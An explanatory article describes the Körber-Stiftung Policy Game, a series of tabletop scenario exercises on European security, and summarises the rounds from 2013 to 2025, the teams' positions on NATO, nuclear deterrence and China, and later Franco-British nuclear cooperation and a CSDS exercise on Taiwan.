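# The Körber Policy Game: crisis scenario exercises on security and technology

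## What is the Körber Policy Game, and how is a round played?

The Körber Policy Game is a series of private scenario exercises on foreign and security policy that the German foundation Körber-Stiftung has run since 2013. In each round, a small group of politicians, officials and experts splits into teams by country, and each team works out what to advise its government in an invented crisis. Afterwards, the organisers usually write and publish a short outcome report with findings and policy recommendations.

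The entrepreneur Kurt A. Körber set up Körber-Stiftung in Hamburg in 1959. The foundation usually holds the rounds in Berlin, where it has an office. Its report on the first round, *Crisis Management in Eastern Europe* (2013), put its assets at 510 million euros, including all of Körber AG, a group of engineering firms, and its yearly budget for charitable work at about 15 million. *Previous Körber Policy Games*, the foundation's web page on the older rounds, says the series aims to formulate policy options for Germany and its partners and to understand better what the other actors in a crisis want.

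### A scenario exercise is not a wargame

A scenario exercise is a structured discussion in which participants respond to an invented but plausible course of events. It is less combative than the word "game" suggests. *Cybersecurity Exercises for Policy Work* (Beigel and Schuetze, 2021) describes wargames as centred on conflict or rivalry between sides, with scenarios of attack and defence. It contrasts them with tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a hypothetical scenario, usually with a facilitator, and describe the steps they would take as it unfolds. The paper is about cyberattacks, but the distinction also applies to diplomacy. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, similarly distinguishes tabletop exercises from red teaming, where one team plays hostile outsiders and probes the other for weaknesses.

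The Körber Policy Game is a tabletop exercise in which nobody wins and no team attacks another. Even when a Russian team took part, as in 2013 and 2018, it advised Moscow on the scripted events, just as the Americans advised Washington. In a wargame, a clever opponent can disrupt a plan that looked sound on paper, but in a Körber round the scenario writers have to create those disruptions.

### The course of a round

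The fullest account of the method is a note in Körber-Stiftung's *Europe Home Alone*, the report on the 2022 round. Participants receive the scenario on the day of the event, which makes it hard for them to arrive with a position their ministry has cleared. Scenarios are set in the short- to medium-term future, in practice from one year to a little over three years ahead. The 2018 scenario looked twelve months ahead. The one in Körber-Stiftung's *European Security in Crisis* (July 2019) ran from February to November 2021, and the 2022 scenario reached into the autumn of 2025.

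A scenario normally has three game moves. Each move is a stage of the story that raises the pressure, and the teams deliberate after it. To keep the exercise manageable, everyone is asked to assume that anything the scenario does not mention carries on as it is. For example, if no move touches the German governing coalition or the price of oil, the teams take both as they stand on the day of the game.

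The teams then withdraw and deliberate without contact with one another. Each discusses its country's interests, settles on tactical and strategic recommendations and presents them to all the participants. Joost Hiltermann, then Middle East director of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, took part in the 2018 round. *How Turkey's Ties to the West May Survive the Syrian War* (Hiltermann, 2018) describes a one-day exercise in which the teams reported to the plenary after every move.

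The moves are written beforehand, and the teams' advice does not appear to change them. In the 2022 scenario, Norway asks for a NATO force to deter Russia on the Svalbard archipelago and does not get one. Russian troops then land on one of the islands, whatever the teams have recommended in the meantime. Hiltermann writes that each later move derives from decisions taken in the earlier ones, but he may mean the teams' own line of advice, which they carry forward and cannot easily reverse.

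According to Körber-Stiftung's methodology note, participants form teams of government advisers and develop recommendations "in line with their understanding of their country's national interest". They do not play roles such as president or foreign minister. A round therefore produces advice rather than decisions, and a team that recommends sending troops does not have to find a majority in parliament for it. The organisers also say that they try to include diverse political views in each team, so a team's position may be a compromise among people who would vote differently at home.

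All discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who was there. Quotations in the outcome reports are therefore anonymous.

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow think tank, has nevertheless published some participants' names. It listed five of its members and experts who attended in 2013, including its director general, Andrey Kortunov, and Fyodor Lukyanov, chairman of the Council on Foreign and Defence Policy. Each team that year had four to six people, so these five must have made up most or all of the Russian team. By their titles, they were scholars and think-tank figures. RIAC's *Berlin Hosts International Situation Analysis on Crisis Management around Turkey*, from 2018, also lists five Russians, again including Kortunov and Lukyanov.

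The scenario is meant to give participants something concrete to argue about. The organisers say it "does not seek to predict the future and is not a forecasting tool", and Körber-Stiftung's *From Bad to Worse*, the report on the 2024 round, describes the developments in the scenarios as "plausible – not necessarily probable". The organisers also state in the outcome reports that the analysis is the authors' own and not necessarily the participants'. The recommendations at the end of a report are thus the organisers' conclusions from the day, and the teams did not vote on them.

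### The rounds from 2013 to 2025

| Date | Question | Country teams | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | What if Ukraine joins Russia's customs union and its west secedes? | Germany, Poland, Russia, United States | None named |
| April 2014 | What if China and Japan clash over disputed islands? | Germany, France, United Kingdom, United States | None named |
| May 2015 | What follows a nuclear deal with Iran? | Iran, Saudi Arabia, United States, one joint team for Germany, France and the United Kingdom | None named |
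| July 2018 | Where does Turkey turn in a crisis over Syria? | Russia, Turkey, United States, one European team | None named |
| July 2019 | What if the United States leaves NATO? | France, Germany, Poland, United Kingdom, United States | International Institute for Strategic Studies |
| 2020 | What becomes of the European Union after COVID-19? | Not named | None named |
| May 2021 | What would Europe do in a conflict over Taiwan? | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom | Chatham House, Asia-Pacific Programme |
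| June 2022 | What if Donald Trump returns? | France, Germany, Poland, United Kingdom | Atlantic Council |
| May 2023 | How can Europe keep up its support for Ukraine? | Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden | None named |
| June 2024 | What if Russia wins in Ukraine? | France, Germany, Poland, United Kingdom | None named |
| June 2025 | What if war returns to Bosnia and Herzegovina? | France, Germany, Türkiye, United Kingdom | Dimitar Bechev, Carnegie Europe |

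The foundation lists no reports for 2016 and 2017, and none of the listed rounds is about artificial intelligence. In April 2026, the newest entry on the project page, Körber-Stiftung's *Körber Policy Game*, was the 2025 round. There could still be a 2026 round, because every round with a published date has taken place between April and July.

Until 2018 the foundation tended to seat countries from opposite sides of a real dispute together, as it did with Russia, Poland and the United States, and with Iran and Saudi Arabia. Since 2019 every team it has named has come from a NATO member or, in the round behind Körber-Stiftung's *Stress Test for Europe* (2023), from Sweden, which was then waiting to join. The United States has had no team since 2019. In recent rounds, the scenario writers have therefore determined how Russia, China and the United States behave.

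### The early rounds

The first round, in May 2013, dealt with Ukraine, whose president, Viktor Yanukovych, was wavering between an association agreement with the EU and a customs union led by Russia. In the scenario, a faltering economy pushes the government into the customs union, mass protests break out, and ten regions west of Kyiv declare independence as "West Ukraine". Many participants found this realistic, and one suggested that the EU should sign its agreement soon to prevent it.

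None of the four teams wanted Ukraine divided, and all rejected military intervention. The Russian team proposed that Russia and the EU both suspend every integration project with Ukraine, and the idea won broad support. The team also ruled out a show of force by the Black Sea Fleet in Crimea, but said military restraint would be difficult if the situation there escalated. Körber-Stiftung concluded that east-west competition over Ukraine was weaker than generally assumed.

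Less than ten months later, Russian troops seized Crimea. This overturned the organisers' main finding. The qualification about Crimea, which they left out of their summary of results, in hindsight seems the most informative thing anyone said. The scenario was fairly close to what happened. A turn towards Moscow did bring mass protests, but the country broke apart in the south and east rather than the west.

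The foundation set the second round, in April 2014, around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu. Körber-Stiftung's *Security in East Asia* (2014) describes an armed confrontation there, complicated by a mutual trade embargo and a request from the Dalai Lama to visit Germany. Neither China nor Japan had a team. The four Western teams all rejected economic sanctions against either country and would have avoided taking sides for as long as possible. If the incident escalated, the American team would have put US forces in Japan on red alert but sent no reinforcements to the region.

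The teams differed on whom to consult. The German team repeatedly called for a common position with France and Britain, but the French and British teams looked to Washington, and the American team focused more on its Asian allies than on any European one. The organisers recommended that the three European countries hold a strategic dialogue on Asian security, which was roughly what the German team had asked for and the French and British teams had shown little interest in.

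The 2015 round had only two moves. It took place on 9 May, while Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Germany, France and the United Kingdom) were still negotiating over the Iranian nuclear programme. The first move supposed that they had reached an agreement. In the second, Damascus and large parts of Lebanon fell to two jihadist groups, Islamic State and the al-Nusra Front. Körber-Stiftung's *Cooperation or Confrontation?* (2015) mostly describes how little this changed relations between the Iranian and Saudi teams, neither of which approached the other for substantial talks. The European team was ready to join air strikes if it had regional support, but neither Iran nor Saudi Arabia would enter an alliance. An American participant remarked that even Israelis and Palestinians were in more frequent contact. The participants concluded that a nuclear agreement would more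 likely sharpen the rivalry than ease it. Including both adversaries helped here, because a Western team guessing at Saudi or Iranian views could easily have supposed that a common enemy would bring them together.

For the 2018 round, the foundation published two essays under the title *Does Turkey still belong to the West?* instead of the usual summary of team positions. Andreas Nick, a member of the German parliament, wanted to strengthen Turkey's Western ties without co-opting or excluding the country. Taha Özhan, who had chaired the Turkish parliament's foreign affairs committee until that June, thought the question had lost its meaning because the "geopolitical West" was itself in doubt.

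Hiltermann is the source for what the teams did. The third move brought a major escalation between Turkey and the Syrian government. The Turkish team urged moderation and proposed opening a channel to Damascus. The Russian team, conciliatory at first, hardened its position and considered arming the Syrian Kurdish militia that Turkey regards as terrorist. The European team resorted to appeals for de-escalation and offers of diplomatic support; one participant called the Europeans vegetarians among carnivores. Still, as the crisis worsened, both the Turkish and the Western side reaffirmed that Turkey belonged in the Western alliance. Hiltermann was impressed by the conversation but called its predictive value feeble.

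Much less is public about the 2020 round. Körber-Stiftung says in one sentence that the participants discussed the consequences of the EU's pandemic recovery fund, along with a possible disintegration of the Union and a further spread of right-wing populism.

### What the partners contribute

Four rounds have had a named outside partner. Judging by the published credits, the partner contributed most in 2019, when two specialists from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank on military affairs, advised on the draft scenario about troop withdrawals and missile deployments. The institute also helped to compile the report and supplied a table of gaps in European military equipment, with prices. Its director of defence analysis and the foundation's programme director then described the round for a wider audience in *European Security in Crisis* (Fix and Giegerich,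 2019), published on the American website War on the Rocks.

The 2021 round took place online. Körber-Stiftung's German page, *Eskalation in der Straße von Taiwan*, lists the teams. Its English report, *Escalation in the Taiwan Strait*, presents the analysis as joint work by the foundation and Chatham House's Asia-Pacific Programme.

In 2022 the partner was the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Its report *Europe home alone* (2022) describes the council's Europe Center as a partner in the exercise itself. Jörn Fleck and Damir Marusic of the Atlantic Council are in the credits for the report's text and concept, and Marusic also took part in the discussions, although the United States had no team. In 2025 the partner was a single scholar, Dimitar Bechev of Carnegie Europe, a think tank in Brussels. Körber-Stiftung's *Dayton Dilemma* lists him as having cooperated on the round but does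 not specify which parts of the work were his.

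## What did the teams do when American protection fell away?

European members of NATO depend on the United States for collective defense and nuclear protection. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, the allies treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Under extended nuclear deterrence, or the nuclear umbrella, a nuclear power promises to protect its allies with its own nuclear weapons. The scenario writers put both in doubt in three rounds. In 2019 they had the United States leave NATO, in 2022 they had it refuse to help an ally retake territory, and in 2024 they combined a Russian victory in Ukraine with the prospect of an American withdrawal from Europe.

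### 2019: the United States leaves NATO

The 2019 scenario opens in February 2021, when a re-elected Donald Trump declares NATO obsolete and gives notice of withdrawal. Washington starts to bring home all its forces, including nuclear weapons and missile defences, and offers security guarantees only to individual countries. In May, an armed group backed by pro-Russian parties occupies the parliament of a NATO member in the Western Balkans and demands that the country leave the alliance. Russian warships block the ports, and several dozen soldiers without insignia are heading for the capital.

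By November the American forces have gone. Russia test-fires short-range missiles in Kaliningrad and announces it will station a cruise missile with a range of more than 4,500 kilometres in western Russia. It also wants NATO's remaining rotating troops out of the Baltic states. The round now tests strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no strong incentive to strike first or escalate a crisis. France and Britain still have their own nuclear weapons, but Germany, Poland and the Baltic states no longer have American protection.

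Most of the European teams first tried to change Washington's mind. The German team was ready to offer concessions on trade and energy as well as higher defence spending. Fix and Giegerich concluded that a threat to abandon NATO might get results, but the Europeans would still not have regained their ally. The American team wanted a package covering trade and defence, along with support on Iran and coordination on China, and even the missile crisis would not have brought an immediate return to NATO.

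The Balkan crisis was a hard case for Article 5 because it was a hybrid attack, meaning hostile action below open war. The French team expected the remaining allies to disagree about invoking the article and preferred an ad hoc coalition. The British team also expected deadlock and proposed starting with Article 4, which provides only for consultations, to avoid discrediting Article 5. The German team supported invoking Article 5, and the Polish team wanted consultations under either article, followed by action. Körber-Stiftung writes that most teams expected a struggle to agree, but it reports this only for the French and the British in its accounts of the individual teams.

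All four European teams still recommended sanctions on Russia and some kind of military deployment. They seem to have doubted NATO's ability to reach a decision more than their own governments' willingness to act.

They were much further apart on what should replace the old alliance:

| Team | Preferred order | Role for the United States | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | "EU +": an alliance centred on the EU, with collective defence and nuclear deterrence | A bilateral agreement with the new alliance | The French president alone authorises the use of nuclear weapons |
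| Germany | "NATO -": NATO's structures without the United States, plus EU defence capabilities and European nuclear deterrence | May opt in | No appeasement of Russia, no zones of unequal security |
| Poland | NATO as it stands, possibly with Sweden and Finland | May "plug in" again at any time | The principles of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act and the 1990 Paris Declaration |
| United Kingdom | "NATO 2.0": a European alliance separate from the EU, with a single command and credible nuclear deterrence | Clauses that allow US forces to return | No EU army, fair burden-sharing, national control over nuclear weapons |
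| United States | A Europe "standing on its own feet", in a form for Europeans to define | Negotiates with individual countries | No subsidies for European security |

The important disagreement on nuclear deterrence was between France and Britain, over the EU's role. They agreed that each would keep control of its own weapons. The French team would have considered extending its nuclear umbrella to EU members, in consultation with London. The British team was willing to work with France on a credible deterrent for Europe but opposed any institutional link to the EU.

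The German team wanted to ask France and Britain to extend their nuclear umbrellas and to explore what the 2019 Franco-German Aachen Treaty might offer. It was undecided about German nuclear weapons and assumed that voters would strongly oppose them. The Polish team's first choice was to stay under the American umbrella. Its second was French and British protection for the rest of Europe, which neither country had yet offered. If that failed too, the team expected nuclear weapons to spread among European states, but this was a prediction and not a recommendation that Poland build a bomb.

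The French team expected that French protection would also come at a significant cost to France and revive the burden-sharing debate, this time among Europeans. Körber-Stiftung thought the debate would concern Germany most.

None of the teams accepted Russia's proposals for a new security treaty. The British team had assumed Germany would probably be interested in dialogue with Moscow, but the German team rejected appeasement.

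### The missing equipment

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) estimated what equipment Europeans would lack in a limited conventional war against another state. The most expensive item was 102 to 120 long-range air-defence batteries, such as the American Patriot, at $88–104 billion, or nearly $870 million each. The institute also listed 2,500 to 3,750 main battle tanks ($25–38 billion), 264 fighter aircraft ($25–31 billion) and 16 air-defence destroyers ($31–33 billion).

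The nine items in the table would cost about $220–271 billion in total, with long-range air defence making up roughly two-fifths of that. These figures are in 2019 prices and cover only the purchase, not crews, training or maintenance. The list includes nothing nuclear, so a Europe that bought everything on it would still have needed a way to respond to Russian nuclear threats.

Time was a problem as well as money. The organisers estimated that Europe would need more than a decade to build a convincing defence, but in the scenario the missile crisis comes only nine months after Trump's announcement. The Polish team thought that only building up European missile defences could prevent such a crisis. If so, governments would have had to start years before the announcement.

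### 2022: Trump returns and Russia lands on Bear Island

In 2022, the French, German, Polish and British teams met four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their scenario starts in January 2025, when Trump returns to office after a bitterly contested election. He offers Britain a free-trade agreement, promises Hungary full support if it leaves the EU, and says he wants to lift sanctions on Russia and stop supplying weapons to Ukraine.

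By June 2025 Russia is gaining ground in Ukraine. Trump presses the Europeans to join harsh sanctions on China, cuts exports of liquefied natural gas to Europe and announces that he will withdraw the US troops who have arrived on NATO's eastern flank since February 2014. Britain, Poland and the Baltic states can each have a separate security deal with Washington if they side with him against China.

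In the scenario, Russian troops land on Bear Island, an uninhabited part of Norway's Svalbard archipelago, on 1 October. Norway invokes Article 5. Moscow says it does not want a war with NATO but will respond with nuclear weapons to any attempt to retake the island. Congress allows US Marines to deploy to mainland Norway but rejects American involvement in retaking the island.

All four teams would have helped Norway, if necessary without the United States, in what they called a "NATO-minus-one" framework. The French and British teams were ready to send troops if Norway asked. The German team offered ground forces and regarded French and British participation as crucial because both countries have nuclear weapons. The French team also proposed sending Rafale fighters to Finland and Sweden, at first without nuclear weapons and then with a nuclear capability in rotation, to show that France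 was serious. It said Russia's threats would not deter it.

Körber-Stiftung reports that the teams considered the Svalbard crisis manageable without Washington, but not the war in Ukraine. Their advice suggests that Svalbard seemed easier because they faced a limited operation on an ally's territory, had a clear obligation under Article 5, and could use a British-led multinational force that was already available. Ukraine needed weapons and money for as long as the war lasted, and Europe would also have had to maintain sanctions that Washington was partly lifting. The German team doubted that Europeans could raise as much as the United States, and the French team expected the situation in Ukraine to deteriorate and saw little that anyone could do. The Polish and British teams vowed to keep supporting Kyiv anyway.

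The teams may have been too confident about Svalbard. Russia had explicitly threatened a nuclear response, but the published scenario stops before anyone tries to retake the island, so the teams could recommend retaking it without having to face Russia's next move. They also disagreed about "horizontal escalation", which means putting pressure on Russia somewhere else, for example by closing the Baltic Sea to it. The French and British teams favoured more pressure in Ukraine. The Polish team discussed sending its own troops there but did not agree to do so, and the German team could not decide whether to create trouble for Russia on other fronts at all. The teams left this question unresolved, although it was perhaps the most dangerous decision in the round for strategic stability.

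### Why the French team hesitated and the Polish team did not

The French team was bold about Svalbard but cautious about a permanent guarantee for Eastern Europe. It worried that France could not offer a deterrent as credible as the American one, so it wanted to manage expectations among the eastern allies. One participant said that France cannot replace the United States in deterring a nuclear superpower like Russia. These positions are compatible because sending aircraft to one crisis shows resolve for weeks or months, while extended deterrence would require France to convince Russia, year after year, that it would risk its own destruction to defend Poland or Estonia. France would have to do this with an arsenal much smaller than Russia's.

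The Polish team had reached the same conclusion and did not regard French commitments and capabilities as credible. It considered American soldiers in Eastern Europe indispensable. If they left for good, the team wanted to negotiate access to US nuclear sharing, under which allies host American bombs and train their own pilots to deliver them.

Trump's bilateral offer thus gave the team much of what it wanted in return for a small concession, a tougher line on Beijing within the rules of the EU's single market. As one quotation in the report puts it, "China is not an issue for Poland. Russia is." The team would have accepted immediately, although it knew that this might undermine NATO. It was also confident that Polish politicians could "sweet-talk" Trump.

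The organisers call this bilateralisation, meaning separate security deals between the United States and single European states in place of collective defence. The French team feared that a Polish deal would weaken NATO's mutual pledge and divide the EU. The German team wanted to present any bilateral guarantees as part of NATO, and advised everyone to act as if Article 5 and the American nuclear guarantee were still intact until Washington said otherwise. This would have gained time but done little to reassure the Polish team, which had just watched American troops leave.

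### 2024: Russia wins in Ukraine

The 2024 round again had French, German, Polish and British teams. In its scenario, Russia had won decisively and left Ukraine a "rump state", NATO was discredited, and security in Moldova was worsening. The teams also discussed what they would do if a second Trump administration sought a deal with Putin. Körber-Stiftung did not publish the individual moves or separate accounts of each team's position.

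All four teams wanted to keep supporting what remained of Ukraine, including with weapons. The Polish team saw a Ukrainian defeat as a threat to Poland's existence. Each team wanted to prevent a deal made without its country's involvement, but Körber-Stiftung notes that they failed to come up with a joint strategy.

The teams also disagreed over how much to concede to keep the United States in Europe. The German and Polish teams were considerably more worried about an American withdrawal than the French team, and would have gone further to prevent it. The French and British teams were more open to a transactional approach to Washington. This may be because France and Britain have their own nuclear weapons, so they could bargain harder with less to fear if negotiations failed. The organisers do not draw this connection, but it fits the positions in the earlier rounds. The British team described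 itself as "caught in the middle" and saw a possible role as broker.

All four teams were ultimately prepared to send soldiers to Moldova as part of a multinational contingent to deter Russia. Moldova is not in NATO, so no treaty obliged them to do this. In the scenario, support for Ukraine had just failed, and one participant summed up the lesson as "We did not go boldly enough, fast enough."

The organisers recommended that other European states talk to France and Britain about a European nuclear umbrella, so that they would have contingency plans. They also advised Paris and London to examine how reduced American cooperation would affect their own nuclear programmes. The question matters more for Britain, whose submarines carry American-made missiles. This dependence also weakens the case for relying on Britain as a substitute protector, as the German team did in 2019 and 2022.

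### Nuclear protection across the three rounds

The German teams of 2019 and 2022 both looked to France and Britain for nuclear protection, and the British teams were willing to do more. The French team would have considered extending its nuclear umbrella in 2019, but tried to dampen such hopes in 2022. This difference may not reflect a change in French thinking. The United States had left NATO in the 2019 scenario but was still a member in the 2022 one, which made the need for a replacement less urgent in 2022, and the teams may have had different members.

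The Polish preference for American protection was steadier. In 2019 the team named French and British weapons as an alternative, but by 2022 it no longer believed in the French option. Like the Polish team, the British team of 2019 kept a private fallback, in its case a bilateral arrangement with Washington.

After all three rounds, the organisers warned against bilateralisation. In 2019 they called for measurable commitments to the countries in the east, and in 2022 they urged Western Europeans to meet those allies "more than halfway". This seems the right remedy, given what the Polish teams said. A French or German commitment they believed in might have changed their calculation, whereas appeals to unity would not have.

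### Where French and British cooperation stands in 2026

Since the 2024 round, European governments have begun the kind of talks that the organisers recommended. In July 2025 France and Britain signed the Northwood Declaration, agreeing to coordinate their independent nuclear forces and set up a joint Nuclear Steering Group. The group first met in Paris that December. British representatives also became the first foreigners to observe Poker, a French exercise that simulates a nuclear strike, according to China Military Online's *First-ever UK-France joint nuclear exercise reflects Europe's security anxiety* (2026).

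On 2 March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a policy of "forward deterrence" and said France would increase its number of nuclear warheads. China Military Online's *How will France's nuclear expansion reshape Europe's security landscape?* (2026) reports that he spoke at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. The policy provides for deploying nuclear-capable Rafale jets across Europe and working more closely with allies on early warning, communications and intelligence.

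Ten European countries were working with France on nuclear deterrence by late October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. They include Britain, Germany, four Nordic countries and Poland, although the Polish team had a low opinion of French guarantees in 2022. Their involvement varies, and France keeps sole control of its weapons, as the French team insisted in 2019.

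Höller (2026) reported in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* that the two countries set up a panel on nuclear deterrence in March, apparently with tacit American backing. A nuclear-capable Rafale later stayed temporarily at Nörvenich air base near Cologne, according to Höller's *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (2026). The Netherlands has its own steering group with France, and The Hague Insider's *First meeting of new Nuclear Steering Group between France and the Netherlands* (2026) covered the group's first meeting in October.

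Cooperation with Britain has gone furthest. On 20 and 21 October, Royal Air Force Typhoons escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike during an exercise called Rummy. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and both countries keep national control over their forces, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the exercise a revolution for the French Strategic Air Forces, which had operated entirely on their own since the 1960s. In November the two governments agreed to start using each other's national trial facilities (Cabinet Office, *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration*, 2026).

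French Rafales flew with Swedish Gripen fighters over northern Sweden from 16 to 18 November, in what the Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* presents as the first exercise under the two countries' forward deterrence framework. The French team had proposed something close to this in 2022, when it wanted to send Rafales to Sweden and Finland. But Ruitenberg (2026), in *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, noted that the exercise took place in peacetime and without nuclear weapons, and that the two defence ministries said it was not directed at any country.

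None of this replaces the American nuclear umbrella. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, says that the French plan supplements the existing guarantees. *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, says that the plan's success depends on NATO's extended deterrence continuing. If that is correct, the French team's doubts from 2022 still apply to the case the rounds examined, in which the Americans have gone.

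France is negotiating with its partners one at a time, and they compare notes afterwards. This could create some of the same mistrust as bilateralisation, though it differs from what the organisers meant by that term because nobody is giving up collective defence for it. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns of fragmented signals and friction over bases unless Paris coordinates carefully with NATO allies. Aylin Matlé, in RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, finds that the debate still lacks an understanding of joint responses and near-term steps.

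Time may be the larger problem. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expects the process to take 10 to 15 years. France elects a new president in spring 2027, and Marine Le Pen's far-right camp is ahead in the polls. The Wall Street Journal reports that the French government designed the policy to be acceptable to her party too.

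## What have the rounds said about technology?

In the published rounds, technology is either something Europe has to get from others or something an enemy uses to attack. The teams worried about chips, rare earths and missile defences, and about cyberattacks at home. None of the listed rounds is about artificial intelligence, and technology has not become more prominent over time. After the 2024 round, Körber-Stiftung did little more than advise European states to prepare their economies for further decoupling from China. The 2025 round was about Bosnia.

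### Taiwan and the supply of chips

The French, German, Italian and British teams in the May 2021 round said the most about technology. Their scenario combined trade tensions with the threat of a Chinese intervention in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. The Biden administration was then taking a hard line on Beijing and expected the Europeans to join it.

A crisis over Taiwan would threaten the supply of advanced chips, because the island dominates their production and other countries would need years to replace its factories. DGAP (2024) warned that such a crisis could bring Taiwan's chip industry to a standstill and devastate the German and European economies. China could do this without damaging any factories, because Taiwan depends on gas that arrives by ship. *Europe's Taiwan Dilemma* (Szatkowski, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent exercise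 in which the Taiwanese side responded to a blockade by cutting chip production to save power.

According to Körber-Stiftung, the 2021 teams were very worried about damage to their economies, especially in vulnerable sectors such as semiconductors. They recommended diversifying supply chains and surveying Europe's access to critical goods and technologies, including rare earths, which are metals needed for magnets and electronics. The chips come from Taiwan, and a war would cut off the supply even if no one intended to. Most rare earths come from China, which could withhold them to punish Europe for taking sides. A European government could therefore lose important supplies whether it stayed out of the crisis or tried to stop it.

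If fighting broke out, the teams preferred internationally coordinated economic sanctions to military action. The German and Italian teams were the most reluctant to use force. All the teams were wary of a role for NATO because they thought Article 5 would not apply. They also could not decide whether protecting Taiwan's democracy would justify going to war. The German team doubted that a government in Berlin could persuade voters to support direct involvement so far away.

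The preference for sanctions is hard to reconcile with two other things the teams said. They expected a blockade of Taiwan to lead to military escalation if it lasted more than a few days, which leaves little time to coordinate sanctions that nobody has prepared. Sanctions on China would also invite countersanctions against the industries the teams wanted to protect. The German team proposed a European Solidarity Fund to cushion EU economies against Chinese measures. Because Germany trades so much with China, it would probably have been both the fund's largest contributor and its largest beneficiary.

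The organisers first recommended surveying in advance Europe's economic dependencies, its potential leverage and pressure points, and the likely fallout from sanctions and countersanctions. They also advised Europeans to tell Washington in advance how much support to expect, especially military support. This would have been difficult because the teams disagreed about how much to give. The British team stressed its special relationship with the United States but feared getting caught up in an escalation. The French and Italian teams rejected unconditional alignment and hoped that a common EU position would give them some influence over the Americans. The German team recommended "as much damage control as possible, and as much transatlantic solidarity as necessary".

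### Export controls as something to trade

The 2021 teams also discussed whether competition between the United States and China over technological supremacy was in Europe's interest. Körber-Stiftung reports no conclusion. The answer affects export policy, because a government that thinks Europe gains nothing from the competition has little reason to restrict its own technology exports to China, except as a favour to Washington.

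In the 2022 game's scenario, Trump demanded sanctions on China. According to Körber-Stiftung, the German team saw no German interest in sanctions but wanted the EU to bargain. Europe would show willingness to restrict exports and limit outbound investment, meaning its companies' investment in foreign ones, in return for US trade concessions. The French team wanted the EU to agree on a joint policy and take it to the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum for regular talks between the two sides.

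The usual argument for export controls is that they keep militarily useful technology from a rival. A government that believes this would impose them without asking for anything in return, and would not lift them because a tariff dispute had gone badly. The German team's approach makes more sense if the controls matter mainly to Washington. It still exposes Germany to Chinese retaliation, and the organisers noted that Germany's economic dependence on China put it in a particularly difficult position.

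Körber-Stiftung, which organised the 2023 round, suggested that if a new American administration preferred deals to shared values, Europe could offer sanctions on Beijing and a military presence in the Indo-Pacific in exchange for Washington's continued support for Ukraine. Two years earlier, the teams had considered sanctions as a response to China's own actions.

### Taiwan again, with Russia added

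In early November 2025 the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS), a research centre in Brussels, ran its own tabletop exercise on how Europe would respond to a crisis over Taiwan. It was larger than a Körber round and worked differently. Players in a "blue" cell represented ten European governments, the EU institutions and NATO's leadership, while those in a "green" cell represented the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan. A "red" cell played China and Russia and challenged the others' responses.

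The players also had to reach decisions. After each briefing, they met in separate NATO and EU sessions, held quick bilateral talks to imitate back-channel diplomacy, and then settled their positions in simulated meetings of the North Atlantic Council and the European Council. They were academics and policy experts with no official mandate, and they had to judge how each government or institution would probably behave. Körber teams give advice instead of predicting behavior, which may partly explain differences between the two exercises.

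| Move | What happens | How the Europeans respond |
|---|---|---|
| October 2028: quarantine | China imposes a "tax compliance regime" on ships bound for Taiwan, while Russia builds pressure from Belarus | They contest the measure at the United Nations, prepare evacuations and study the economic risks |
| November 2028 to January 2029: blockade | China authorises force against ships heading for Taiwan, the United States blockades Chinese shipping in turn, and hybrid attacks shut down the port of Rotterdam | They strengthen defences against Russia, prepare possible trade retaliation and refuse to recognise Taiwan |
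| March 2029: open conflict | China strikes military and energy sites in Taiwan and seizes Kinmen and the Pescadores | They agree on narrow sanctions and help to supply American forces with munitions |

These Europeans made much the same choices about using force as the Körber teams had in 2021. Germany, Italy and NATO as an alliance refused to send forces to the Indo-Pacific. Britain went furthest, deploying an aircraft carrier to the Indian Ocean and joining the American counter-blockade.

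The Europeans were more hesitant about sanctions. During the quarantine, the United States proposed a fixed tariff on Chinese goods, and Britain supported it. Spain suggested a smaller tax on Chinese ships entering European ports. Most EU members, including Germany and the Netherlands, refused any coercive measure until the European Commission had assessed the effects sector by sector. They worried about semiconductors, medicines, raw materials and ports. Even in open war, they agreed only on targeted measures against critical Chinese sectors and rejected anything as broad as the sanctions on Russia. Szatkowski and colleagues note that caution from a few states, above all Spain and Germany, was enough to cause the deadlock, and that the more China-friendly governments were not in the game.

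The Körber teams chose sanctions in response to a military escalation, whereas the hardest arguments at CSDS came earlier, over a tax on shipping. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Europeans became less resolute after 2021. But recommending sanctions in principle is clearly easier than adopting them when presented with a list of vulnerable industries. The Commission study that the players demanded was close to what the organisers had recommended in 2021, and the players seem to have assumed that no usable study would be ready by 2028.

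Russia's role had also changed. In 2021 the Körber teams could not decide whether Russia would side with China or might act as a mediator. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following February, and the CSDS scenario has Russia and China acting together from the start. The designers ruled out a full Russian attack on NATO so that the European theatre would not dominate the exercise. Russia was still the players' main military concern, partly because American forces were leaving for the Pacific.

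In the third move, the player representing the EU's foreign policy chief made the most original proposal, an "Atlantic Corridor" that would protect a supply line across the North Atlantic. European factories would send munitions and components to the United States for use in Asia, and American reinforcements could come the other way if Russia attacked. The Europeans liked it because they could help Taiwan without fighting China or breaking off relations with Beijing.

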